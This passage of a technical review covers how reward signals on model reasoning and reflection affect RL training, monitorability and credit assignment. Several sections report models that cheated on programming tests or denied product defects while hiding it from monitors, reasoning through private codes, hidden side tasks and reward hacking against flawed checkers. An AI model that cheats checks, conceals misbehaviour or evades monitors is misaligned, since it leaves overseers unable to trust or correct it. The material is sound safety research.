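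Anthropic disclosed a larger accident in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error had given reward code access to the model's private reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes came from operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

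The 8% measures exposure, and exposed reasoning did not necessarily influence the reward. A program that checks a spreadsheet's total doesn't use the model's reasoning, even if it can read it. But Anthropic says that in some cases the graders included preference models, which score how good a response seems. A stated plan to cut corners could well have affected those scores.

Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how the model reasons, but thinks it is plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In one test of carrying out a hidden side task, the model succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long reasoning, compared with roughly zero for earlier models, though this could simply reflect a more capable model. On maths problems, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance,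 so it was apparently not using a private code there. The report includes no comparison run without the error, so Anthropic's evidence about the effects is weaker than OpenAI's.

### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Developers may be able to reward reasoning text without damaging it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward private reasoning if it makes the model's own output easier to predict. They use no monitor, no labels for good or bad behaviour and no outcome reward.

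For each prompt x, the trainer samples n pairs of reasoning z and output o, and gives pair i the reward

r_i = [log p(o_i | x, z_i) − log(average over k of p(o_i | x, z_k))] / (length of o_i).

The first term measures how likely the output is after the reasoning that preceded it. The second measures how likely it is on average across the n pieces of reasoning for the same prompt. The difference estimates how much information the reasoning adds to the prompt.

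Suppose that two of four rollouts of the March question end in the same query, which counts distinct customers. These invented figures show how likely that query would be after each rollout's reasoning:

| Rollout | Reasoning | Probability of the query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "A customer can order twice, so I need distinct customers." | 90% |
| 2 | "I'll write a query and see." | 30% |
| 3 | "This looks simple." | 30% |
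| 4 | "Each row is one order, so I'll count the rows." | 10% |

The average is 40%. If only rollouts 1 and 2 wrote the query, the first earns log(0.9/0.4) = 0.81 and the second earns log(0.3/0.4) = −0.29, before division by the query's length. The rewards differ because only the first rollout explained the query they both wrote. If all four rollouts had reasoned like the first, each would earn zero for this query, because a reader could then have predicted it from the prompt alone.

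The reward does not depend on whether the query is right. Reasoning that clearly leads to counting rows, followed by a query that counts rows, can score just as well when counting rows is the wrong approach. OPERA instead rewards reasoning for making a reference answer more likely.

Anwar and colleagues add two safeguards. They cap the rewards within each group at the 75th percentile, so that training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. They also limit how far the probability of an output, given the same prompt and reasoning, may drift from the original model's. Without that limit, the model could make its reasoning informative through a private code, for example by letting "this looks simple" stand for counting distinct customers. The reward changes only the reasoning tokens, and the limit applies only to the output tokens.

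They first tried to repair three models whose reasoning had become less informative. In one case, training GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly had lowered a judge's monitorability rating on hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new objective recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. A reward for longer reasoning did about as well, so this test is the weakest evidence of the three for the new objective.

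The other two models misbehaved and concealed it. One cheated on programming tests, and the other denied defects in a company's products. The last column shows what happened when Anwar and colleagues rewarded long reasoning instead:

| Rate (%) | Before | After | Length reward instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming: solutions that cheat | 86.3 | 26.6 | 64.4 |
| Programming: cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4 | 37.4 | 3.9 |
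| Programming: false alarms | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Products: answers that deny a defect | 55.6 | 24.5 | 15.8 |
| Products: denials that the monitor catches | 39.5 | 93.1 | 38.8 |

Multiplying the rate of misbehaviour by the rate at which the monitor misses it gives the share of responses with undetected misbehaviour. Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of solutions to 17%, and undetected denials fell from about 34% of answers to 2%. In the programming test, most of the improvement came from less cheating. Even if the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of the cheating, undetected cheating would have fallen to 26%. Better detection mattered more for the denials. The length reward led to even fewer denials, but mostly because the model refused to answer 67% of the time.

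A reward that doesn't directly penalize cheating can still reduce it. When honest solutions come with clear reasoning and cheating comes with misleading reasoning, the model can earn more by shifting to honest solutions. Anwar and colleagues call this replacement, and they use revelation for cases where the model behaves as before but explains what it is doing. Replacement may not always lead to good behaviour, since the objective doesn't directly reward it.

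The method also helped a 7-billion-parameter model with no known damage. Anwar and colleagues had a second model read part of the first model's reasoning about harmful requests and predict whether the response would be safe. The second model's balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe responses equal weight, rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on one benchmark and by 5.3 points on each of two others. The reasoning became slightly shorter, so length cannot explain the gain. Copying the final answer into the reasoning also explains little of it, because removing such copies hardly changed the results.

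There is only weak evidence that the model's answers came to depend more on its reasoning. On science questions, the share of rollouts in which some passage clearly shifted the answer rose from 37.4% to 41.9% for the abbreviated model, but the error ranges overlap widely.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper on the same objective, proves that shared information between reasoning and output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because the monitor may fail to extract it. It is also unknown whether the gains would last if the model were trained further or deliberately tried to evade the monitor. Extending the method to agents would take much more computation, because it scores every output against every piece of reasoning in the group, which makes 64 combinations for eight rollouts before counting the extra turns.

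### Rewarding a reflection field

Reflection rewards differ in how directly they depend on private reasoning. Zhu's digit, RLCR's confidence and the explanation in Bensal and colleagues' method each appear in a fixed place in the output, and the reward depends on that field or on what follows it. RLERR, OPERA and SAIL-RL instead score the private reasoning itself, as Kansal and Jha's cue-word reward did.

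The case against grading private reasoning applies directly to this second set of methods. OpenAI found no clear damage, but that gives little reassurance here because its affected grader scored only 1.5% of rollouts, and the reasoning had little or no effect on the scores. RLERR's judge scores only the reasoning, and does so in every rollout. Anwar and colleagues' results are more relevant, but they support only a reward for predicting the output. A judge that rewards reasoning for sounding careful could have the opposite effect.

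*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* sorts rewards by whether they align with the reasoning a task requires, are unrelated to it or conflict with it. In a task that required tracking coin flips, a conflicting penalty on length led the model to use abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with certainty. By this standard, a bonus for an accurate verdict looks fairly safe, because the agent can earn it without leaving anything out of its private reasoning.

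Some of the pressure can still affect the private reasoning. Zhu adds the bonus to the reward for the whole rollout, so it also reinforces whatever private reasoning preceded an accurate digit. Bensal and colleagues train only on the explanation's tokens, so the reward doesn't directly reinforce the private reasoning. But habits learned in the explanation may still carry over, because the same parameters produce both kinds of text. Neither study measures monitorability before and after training.

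An agent can also learn to fill in its reflection field dishonestly without any change to its private reasoning. Zhu's bonus compares the verdict with the outcome reward, which can be wrong. Suppose every customer in the test database placed exactly one order in March, so that counting orders happens to give the right number. An agent that notices the flaw in its query earns 1.0 if its verdict is 0 and 1.1 if its verdict is 1. The bonus likewise rewards an agent that has cheated the checker for judging its own result correct.

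In some of the training tasks for Mythos Preview, the transcript already contained misbehaviour, and the model had to admit what had gone wrong and avoid making it worse. Anthropic gave no reward for completing these tasks, because a reward could have encouraged the model to misbehave more covertly.

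## How much does reflection contribute to final results?

A reward for reflection is worth adding only if reflection improves the agent's results. Researchers have tried to measure this by comparing a model's answers before and after it reflects, or by varying the amount of reflection in its training.

### Accuracy at the first answer and at the last

Kang and colleagues, who found that over 90% of reflections in maths leave the answer unchanged, also measured what the rest achieve. They collected 3,427 rollouts from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. A language model then marked every line that stated a possible answer, so that they could compare the first answer in each rollout with the final one. Here are four of the eight models, with the last two columns worked out from the published averages:

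| Model | First answer right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Tokens after the first answer | Net share of wrong first answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5 | 64.4 | 15% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 | 84.7 | 29% | 19% |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0 | 85.0 | 41% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 30% | 14% |

Across all eight, the text after the first answer added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Kang and colleagues report that it made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, slightly more than their averages imply.

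Reflection raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 81.2% to 84.7%, fixing almost a fifth of its errors. Most of the gain came from easier problems. Accuracy rose from 92.2% to 97.4% on 500 problems from the MATH dataset, but only from 81.7% to 82.1% on AIME 2024. Part of the improvement on the easier set may be an artefact. Human checkers accepted 94% of the marked answers, and when the marking model mistakes an intermediate value for an answer, the solver appears to make an error and then correct it.

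Kang and colleagues also removed the reflection after the first answer, by training a small detector to spot that answer as Qwen3-8B wrote it and stopping the reasoning there. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 from the first comparison, and the model used 29.9% fewer tokens. A second small model, which predicted from the question alone whether to allow more reflection, reduced the accuracy loss to 2.9 points and the token reduction to 24.5%.

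Both measurements leave out any checking that happens before the first answer. Suppose the database agent thinks, "I'll count the March rows. Wait, a customer can order twice", before stating a query. That correction may have made the attempt succeed, but Kang and colleagues' method would count it as part of reaching the first answer. Their figures therefore cover only reflection after the first answer, and the total contribution of reflection could be much larger.

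### More reflection in the training data

Models improve when they learn from long rollouts full of reflection, which is surprising if late reflection fixes so little. Kang and colleagues investigated this with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. They took correct solutions that stated the right answer more than six times and made six versions of each, cut off after the first through sixth statements of the answer. The model that had written each solution then added a proper ending. This produced six datasets that differed in how much reflection followed the first answer.

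Longer examples contain more text to learn from, so the researchers trimmed every dataset to 28 million tokens. The one with the least reflection kept 6,754 questions and the one with the most kept 3,405. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each. These are the average differences between the two extremes:

| Source of the solutions | Total gain from more reflection | Gain in first answers | Gain from later reflection |
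|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.05 points | 3.75 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.80 points | 2.65 | 1.15 |

Among the models trained on Qwen3-8B solutions, those trained on the most reflection wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per problem and gained 0.3 points from it. They had mostly learned from the examples to get the answer right the first time.

Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective examples show the model several approaches to the same problem. This is plausible, but exposure to several approaches may have little to do with reflection itself. A solution that confirms its answer five times often includes another method, and a dataset with several separate solutions to each question might work just as well, though they did not train on one.

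One experiment tested whether examples of successful correction teach a model to correct itself. For about 6,000 problems, the researchers had one solution that corrected a wrong answer along the way and another that only confirmed a right one. They varied the share of the first kind in the training data from 0% to 100%. The chance that a trained model followed a wrong answer with a right one showed no trend for either Llama or Qwen, so imitating corrections evidently isn't enough to learn the skill. That chance stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen.

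Reinforcement learning changed reflection's contribution very little. Kang and colleagues compared two open maths models before and after this training. The 7-billion-parameter model's first answers improved by 7.7 points, while the contribution of later reflection rose by 0.1. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. Neither run rewarded reflection separately, and SCoRe's results on self-correction suggest that doing so might increase its contribution more.

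### Taking reflection out of the training loop

*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* introduces ERL, a method that uses reflection only during training. Suppose the database agent counts orders and fails. It reads the feedback, writes the note "count distinct customers", and tries again, seeing the note but not its first attempt. If the second query is right, training rewards both the note and the query. A further step then trains the agent to write the second query from the question alone. The agent also keeps notes that worked and can consult them when it reflects on later tasks.

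The researchers trained two models on two grid puzzles and on HotpotQA questions with a search tool. In FrozenLake, the agent must cross a grid without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban it must push a box to a target. Nobody told the agents the rules or what the symbols meant. The scores below come from tests without any reflection, where 1 is the maximum:

| Model and task | Outcome reward only | ERL | ERL without stored notes | ERL without reflection |
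|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo-3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

Removing reflection lowered the score in all six rows. Each puzzle's test set has only 100 instances, so a score near 0.6 has a standard error of up to 0.05. Qwen's drops of 0.34 and 0.28 are far too large to be due to the choice of test instances, but the smaller drops are less certain.

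However, the drop in score when reflection is removed is a poor measure of what reflection adds. On FrozenLake, Qwen without reflection scored 0.60, well below the 0.86 it reached with ordinary outcome rewards, so something in the reduced version was doing harm. The likely cause is that the agent could see its failed attempt. Without reflection, it sees the full record of its first try and a general instruction to do better, whereas in the full method it sees only the note. Verma's small code models tended to copy a failed program when they could see it, and the same anchoring could have hurt Qwen. Testing a version in which the agent starts again from scratch would show how much of the gap is due to the note.

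In Sokoban, the effect of removing reflection depended on the model. Qwen kept about two thirds of its improvement over outcome rewards (0.53 of 0.81), so most of its gain came from the second attempt and from learning to reproduce successful ones. Olmo lost nearly all of its much smaller gain.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of reflection from the effect of rewarding it, because no version kept the notes without rewarding them. The researchers report that in early runs, when the agent also reflected after successes, it sometimes wrote shortcuts that solved the current puzzle but were useless on any other. In the final method, the agent therefore reflects only after a failed attempt.

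### Training on explanations alone

*Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent only on its own explanations. The agent tries to fix a software bug and then writes four short explanations of what happened. Each identifies an important decision, the evidence for or against it, and when the lesson applies. Training raises the probability of each word in these explanations, whether the attempt succeeded or failed. It uses no reward and never trains directly on the agent's actions. In later attempts, the agent sees no earlier explanations and writes no new ones, so any benefit must come from changes to its parameters.

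They called the method ROFT and applied it to Qwen3.5-4B, with 767 programming tasks that the model sometimes solved and sometimes didn't. They then tested it on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and compared it with several alternatives:

| What the model learns from | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 44.2 |
| Light and colleagues' adaptation of ERL | 45.6 |
| A fixed set of its own attempts, right or wrong | 47.0 |
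| Explanations of a fixed set of attempts | 48.0 |
| GRPO, 40 updates | 48.0 |
| ROFT: explanations of fresh attempts, 20 updates | 49.2 |

ROFT solved 246 of 500 tasks and GRPO solved 240. This 1.2-point gap is too small to rank them, because a single test on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The improvement over the untrained model is more credible because it also appears on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the score rose from 23.9% to 29.0%. The abstract gives 26.8% instead of 29.0%, but the count in the appendix, 212 of 731, supports the higher figure. ROFT was faster than GRPO, taking 4.3 hours for 40 updates compared with 8.3.

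The third row matters more than the comparison with GRPO. Training the model to reproduce its own attempts, including failures, raised its score by 2.8 points without any explanations. The fourth row is the closest match to that run because it also used two attempts per task from the untrained model. It trained the model on the explanations instead of the attempts and scored one point higher, or five tasks out of 500. Much of ROFT's benefit may therefore come from further training on the model's own text about relevant tasks, whatever that text contains.

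Two other experiments suggest that the content does matter. In one, Light and colleagues changed only the instructions for the explanations, asking the agent after each success how it could have solved the task more directly. Its later attempts used 11.7% fewer tokens, though nothing in training penalised length. It also solved slightly fewer of its training tasks (58.4% against 61.6%). In the other, they kept the explanations fixed and doubled the weight of certain passages during a single update. Doubling the weight of corrections raised the success rate on 64 training problems from 50.6% to 54.4%, while doubling the weight of the model's private thinking raised it by less than a point. The difference for corrections has a standard error of 2.1 points, so it is suggestive at best.

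ROFT can also learn from tasks where every attempt fails, which give GRPO no signal. Light and colleagues trained separate copies of the model, each on one task that the model had failed in all 64 attempts. After 40 updates, two of the copies succeeded 1.8% and 3.3% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret because a model with a true success rate of 1.8% would fail all 64 attempts about a third of the time. The evidence is better for a task that began with 2 successes in 64 attempts, where the success rate reached 12% after 40 updates and about 16% after 100.

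### Revisions that repeat the error

Software tasks give an agent plenty to reflect on, such as error messages and test results. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) chose a task with much weaker feedback. They asked eight leading models of the time to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A valid new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy an existing question.

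Three language models judged the results, and a question failed if any judge objected. Of the 256 first attempts, 59 passed. The models were then told which questions had failed, wrote their own explanations of the failures, and wrote replacement questions. The average pass rate rose from 23.0% to 44.1%.

When a replacement also failed, it failed in the same way as the first attempt 85.4% of the time. A few kinds of failure, especially copying, were so common that two failures would often match by chance. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated the chance rate at 74.7% by shuffling the failures within each version of the task. The models repeated their errors at a rate about 11 percentage points above that. These figures cover only replacements that failed, so they don't show how often reflection led to a successful repair.

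The pass rates roughly answer that question. The gain of 21.1 points came from replacing the 77.0% of questions that had failed, so about 27% of the replacements were valid, compared with 23% of first attempts. The results differed between two versions of the task. When the models had to invent questions, about 13% of their replacements passed, compared with 17% of first attempts. When they could adapt existing trick questions, about 44% passed, compared with 29%. Failed questions come disproportionately from harder sessions, so a second try without help would probably do slightly worse than the first. Reflection may therefore have helped a little more than these figures suggest.

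The experiment included a control that most of the retry methods lack, in which the models retried the failed questions without reflecting. This worked about as well as two of the three kinds of reflection, keywords and step-by-step instructions. The third kind, written explanations, did better overall, but the advantage was not statistically significant for six of the eight models.

Some of the apparent failures may be errors by the judges, whose agreement with human raters was only moderate. The models are also well behind those of late 2026, so the exact rates are out of date. The more durable lesson is that a model can misidentify why it failed even when it has the information that it failed. In one example, a model wrongly argued that a well-known lily pad puzzle was not part of the test, submitted it, and submitted it again after reflecting.

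### What 100 questions can detect

Another way to measure a component's contribution is to remove it and see what changes. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection*, designed a reward with four parts, for correctness, efficiency, reflection and diversity. They did not train a model on it. Instead, they turned each part into an instruction in the prompt of an unmodified model and removed the instructions one at a time, using 100 reasoning questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard:

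| Instructions in the prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All four | 73 |
| Without efficiency | 75 |
| Without reflection | 71 |
| Without diversity | 71 |
| Correctness only | 73 |

Accuracy differs by at most 4 points between any two rows, and by at most 2 points between any row and the full prompt. This is much weaker evidence than Yu and colleagues suggest for their hypothesis that no single component is essential. With 100 questions and an accuracy of 73%, the 95% confidence interval around each figure extends almost 9 points in either direction. If the answers in two conditions were independent, the difference between them would have a standard error of 6.3 points, and only a gap of about 12 points or more would be distinguishable from chance.

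A useful reflection component could easily have an effect of 2 percentage points. The researchers would need about 7,700 questions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, or about 1,900 for an effect of 4 points. Using the same questions in each condition reduces these numbers somewhat, because the answers can then be compared in pairs. But the model's score also varied between sessions. In a later session, it scored 81% on the same 100 questions with a single answer, about 7 points more than before.

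The same researchers ran larger tests in which the model criticised its answer and could then revise it, without outside feedback. On 500 BIG-Bench Hard questions, accuracy went from 73.8% to 74.0%. Their breakdown of the first critique helps to explain the small change. The model's answer was wrong on 26% of the questions, and the critique confirmed a wrong answer on 16% of all questions, missing about three errors in five. On another 6%, it proposed changing a correct answer.

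On 500 MATH problems, revision raised accuracy from 26.2% to 40.4%. The starting score is suspiciously low, since Kang and colleagues' models, some with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, scored between 89% and 98% on a set of 500 MATH problems. If the program that extracted the answers missed some because of their format, a second pass could raise the score without correcting any mathematics. A majority vote over three independent answers reached 35.6% without any reflection, which is two thirds of the gain from revision.

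### Training material, repair and feedback

These findings fit together best if reflection matters more for training than for repairing answers at run time. The agents trained with ERL and ROFT improved even though they wrote no reflections when tested, and most of the gain in Reflect, Retry, Reward also came on the first try.

The evidence that unaided repair achieves little is fairly strong for maths and question answering. Kang and colleagues found small gains in all eight of their models, and repeated reflection doesn't seem to help much either. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026) tried up to ten rounds of reflection on medical questions, and accuracy levelled off or fluctuated after the first few. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that on HotpotQA questions of medium difficulty, a prompt to reflect helped when most of a model's sampled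 answers were wrong and often hurt when at least half were right. This is partly because a model can't improve on an answer that is already right. These results don't rule out a large benefit from checks made before the first answer.

The case for reflection as training material is weaker, because other text may work nearly as well. Kang and colleagues did not compare reflection with several separate solutions, the difference in ERL's main comparison may be partly due to the harm from seeing a failed attempt, and ROFT's closest comparison depends on five tasks. These studies make it likely that training on reflection can improve later first attempts. They don't establish that it works better than training on an equal amount of other relevant text, or that rewarding the reflection adds anything to using it.

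Reflection also seems to work better with outside feedback, but feedback improves results even when the reflection is useless. Suppose an agent answers 60% of questions correctly, a perfect checker identifies its failures, and a fresh attempt fixes 30% of them. Its accuracy rises to 72% without any reflection. Without the checker, the agent would have to decide which answers to replace, and would get some of the correct ones wrong. Part of the difference between reflection with and without feedback therefore comes from the checker rather than from better reflection.

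The amount of feedback needed is also unclear. In one version of ROFT, Light and colleagues withheld the final test results from the model when it wrote its explanations, and the trained agent again solved 246 tasks. But the record of each attempt still included the tests that the agent had run itself, so the model had some outside information. Zhu's 3-billion-parameter agents scored 70.2% with one query per question and 72.9% with up to six turns, so acting on query results seems to have helped them only modestly. None of these studies varies the feedback while keeping the task, the model and the number of attempts the same, so the evidence that outside feedback helps comes mostly from comparing different experiments.

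## Can one reflection's share of the credit be isolated?

The ablations in the previous section remove reflection from a whole method and measure the change in its average score. Rewarding a single reflection requires knowing how much it contributed to one attempt. That share isn't always well defined, even if we know every success rate exactly.

### When two skills interact

In this invented example, developers can train a database agent in two skills, reflecting on query results and using them to write better queries.

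| Skills trained | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 40% |
| Reflection alone | 50% |
| Acting alone | 60% |
| Both | 80% |

Training both reflection and acting adds 40 points. Reflection adds 10 if it comes first (from 40% to 50%) and 20 if it comes last (from 60% to 80%). Acting adds 20 if it comes first and 30 if it comes last. The two skills' gains therefore sum to 30 when each is counted first and 50 when each is counted last, and neither sum equals 40. The discrepancy is the interaction between the skills, 80 − 50 − 60 + 40 = 10 points, which the agent gains only when it has both. An accurate criticism helps an agent more if it can write the corrected query. More data would not help to divide those 10 points, because the four rates are already exact.

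The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each skill's contribution over every possible order. Here it gives reflection 15 points and acting 25. Zhang lists its attractive properties: the shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, and a part that contributes nothing gets nothing. (The standard proof that only the Shapley value qualifies also requires that shares add up when two games are combined.) But splitting the interaction equally is still a convention. For an agent that already acts well, reflection training should add 20 points, rather than its Shapley share of 15.

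Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because exact values for n steps require the result for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of those steps. An attempt with six queries and six reflections has 4,096 subsets, and some make little sense, such as one with a criticism of a query that the agent never ran. Sampling reduces the number of subsets to evaluate, but the sample can still include ones like this.

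Steps can also overlap. If an agent raises the same doubt twice and either remark would have been enough for the attempt to succeed, removing only one doesn't change the outcome. Measuring credit by removing one remark at a time therefore gives both zero, even though the attempt would have failed if both were removed.

### Counterfactual credit

Most practical methods measure a narrower quantity, counterfactual credit. This is the expected final result after a step minus the expected final result after an alternative step from the same point, with the same policy finishing both. When there are several alternatives, these methods average their results. The advantage, A = Q − V, is the special case in which the alternatives are drawn from the agent's own policy.

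The answer depends on the alternative and on the policy that continues. These invented success rates are for the moment after the database returns 412, with a careless agent that submits whatever it has and a careful one that re-checks every query first:

| What the agent writes next | Careless agent continues | Careful agent continues |
|---|---|---|
| "A customer may appear twice." | 80% | 90% |
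| "I'll look at a few rows." | 50% | 85% |
| "412 is right." | 10% | 80% |

For the careless agent, the remark about repeat customers is worth 70 points compared with approving the result and 30 compared with looking at some rows. For the careful agent, it is worth 10 and 5 points on the same comparisons. All four figures are correct, so a claim that the remark "contributed 30 points" is incomplete without the alternative used for comparison and the agent's policy. The credit also changes as an agent learns to re-check its work. Each doubt becomes less valuable because the agent would probably have caught the error later without it.

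A before-and-after measurement compares reflecting with answering immediately. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), researchers had a model give an answer, added the word "Wait" to trigger reflection, and then had it answer again. They estimated its success rate from 20 continuations after each round. Sometimes the rate rose from below 5% to nearly 100% within a few rounds, but reflection could also lower it or leave it unchanged. Twenty continuations give only a rough estimate, since zero successes are compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. The researchers warn that the text after "Wait" may contain further reasoning. If the model uses that text to solve the problem again, reflection would get the credit for a second attempt.

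### Fresh continuations from each step

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of measurement into a training method for maths. It replaces PPO's second network with K continuations sampled from the current model at each point in a solution, and uses their average result as the estimated chance of success. A step's credit is the average after it minus the average before it.

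Suppose three of nine continuations succeed from just before the agent's doubt about 412, and seven of nine succeed from just after it. The doubt's credit is 7/9 − 3/9 ≈ 0.44. VinePPO uses nine continuations by default, and with so few, the standard error of this difference is about 0.21. Lowering it to 0.05 would take about 158 continuations from each point. Training can still work despite the noise because the estimates are right on average and the errors partly cancel over many steps, but the credit for any one reflection remains imprecise.

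Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps had little or no effect on the chance of success. PPO's second network was poor at identifying the steps that mattered. For most of training, it was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. VinePPO's extra sampling made each training iteration take up to twice as long for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took for the larger model and one third for the smaller, because each update improved the model more.

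Software usually returns a model to an earlier point by feeding the earlier text back in, but small rounding differences then leave the model in a slightly different internal state. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect at tokens where the model had been nearly undecided. Even between two identical replays, whether a token's credit was positive, negative or zero differed in 9% to 23% of cases. Re-feeding the text added another 14 to 28 percentage points.

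Most of these changes were between zero and a non-zero value, and the errors roughly cancelled on average. The errors therefore do little harm to a method that averages over many steps, but they make individual decisive tokens hard to identify. The disagreement disappeared when Matteson used software whose calculations do not depend on how it groups requests. A whole reflection may be easier to distinguish from this noise than a single token.

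Agents that use tools have a bigger problem, since the text may leave out something that affects the result. For example, an agent might reflect only when the database is overloaded, which its log doesn't record, and succeed every time. Reflection may have rescued the attempts on the overloaded database, and would have made no difference to the others. Or it may have been unnecessary on the overloaded database, and would have ruined the others. The log would be the same in both cases. Zhang proves that in such cases the text, the action and the result aren't enough to determine even whether an action's credit is positive or negative. To determine that, the trainer has to restore the hidden state or make further assumptions.

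### Progress measured by a different policy

VinePPO uses the agent's own policy to finish each attempt. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, use a different one, which they call the prover. A step earns a process reward if it raises the prover's chance of success. In slightly simplified notation, the total signal for a step is

Q(agent) + α · A(prover),

where Q is the agent's own chance of success after the step, A is the change in the prover's chance, and α is a weight.

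The prover has to differ from the agent because policy-gradient training already uses the agent's own advantages on average. Adding them again makes the expected update larger without changing its direction. (VinePPO benefits from the same quantity by estimating it with less noise, which a statement about averages leaves out.)

The prover's strength matters a great deal. One convenient prover makes K attempts with the agent's own policy and keeps the best. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, assuming that it can always recognise a right answer. Take a reflection that raises the agent's own chance from 10% to 30%:

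| Who continues | Before the reflection | After the reflection | Credit in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, one attempt | 10% | 30% | 20 |
| The best of 4 attempts | 34% | 76% | 42 |
| The best of 32 attempts | 97% | almost 100% | 3 |

The strongest prover gives the reflection almost no credit because that prover would have succeeded without it. A very weak prover would also give the reflection almost none, because the prover would fail either way. Setlur and colleagues found that the best-of-4 prover worked best when they used these scores to guide a search for solutions. When they rewarded the model for a strong prover's chance of success, instead of the change in that chance, the model learned only to rephrase the question, since the prover could still solve the problem from there.

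For reinforcement learning, they trained a verifier to predict the prover's progress, so the trainer didn't have to sample new continuations at every step. Models with 2 and 9 billion parameters became over 7% more accurate on maths problems than with outcome rewards alone, and needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the accuracy that outcome rewards gave. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both. These are strong training results, but they don't measure how much a step contributed to the agent's own success. The 42 points in the table are the reflection's value to a prover that gets four tries.

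### Replacing the first mistake

Yang and colleagues' method, InT, has the model write a better alternative to its own mistake. The model compares its failed solution with a reference solution, finds the first error, and proposes a single step to replace it. The researchers then sample continuations from that point. They tested this on 334 hard maths problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all of 128 attempts:

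| Where the model continues from | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The beginning | 0.098% | 40 |
| Just before the error | 0.073% | 31 |
| Just after the error | 0.071% | 29 |
| A correction written without the reference solution | 0.171% | 47 |
| A correction written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |

(The paper gives 32 continuations per problem, but solving 29 problems would then require a success rate of at least 0.27%. The low rates fit 128 continuations.)

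The correction is worth about 1.5 percentage points, whether it is compared with the original error or with what the model would usually write there. The error is plainly wrong, but it gets almost no negative credit when compared with the model's usual choice, because the model did just as badly when it could choose the step again.

This comparison changes one step and keeps everything before it, so it shows the effect of that step much more clearly than comparing two whole attempts. It still doesn't isolate reflection, because the correction both responds to an error and supplies the right next step. Most of the correction's benefit also came from the reference solution, without which it raised the success rate by only 0.1 points.

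The researchers fine-tuned the model on the steps before the error followed by the correction, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy on 40 problems from IMO-AnswerBench, a set of Olympiad-level problems, rose from 11.7% to 25.6%. Reinforcement learning alone reached 23.5%, so it could account for most of that rise. Across four benchmarks, InT's average lead over reinforcement learning alone was slightly larger, at 3 points. Short corrections evidently made better training material than complete rewrites, since a model trained on rewrites of its whole failed solutions scored only 15.5% on IMO-AnswerBench after reinforcement learning.

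### Replaying an agent's decisions

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete attempt to measure credit for an agent with tools. (An earlier version, *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents*, has different figures.) The agent answers questions that require facts from several passages. It can search, read a passage, verify whether the text supports a claim, or give a final answer with a list of supporting evidence. Verification is the closest action to a reflection step. The outcome reward is 1 only if the answer and the entire evidence list are correct, a standard called joint exact match.

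Their method, PCCC-RL, works as follows:

1. The trainer freezes the policy and collects a batch of attempts, saving the state of the tools before every action.
2. A small network, trained on earlier batches, predicts the credit of each action.
3. The trainer selects some actions at random for replay and records the probability with which it selected each one.
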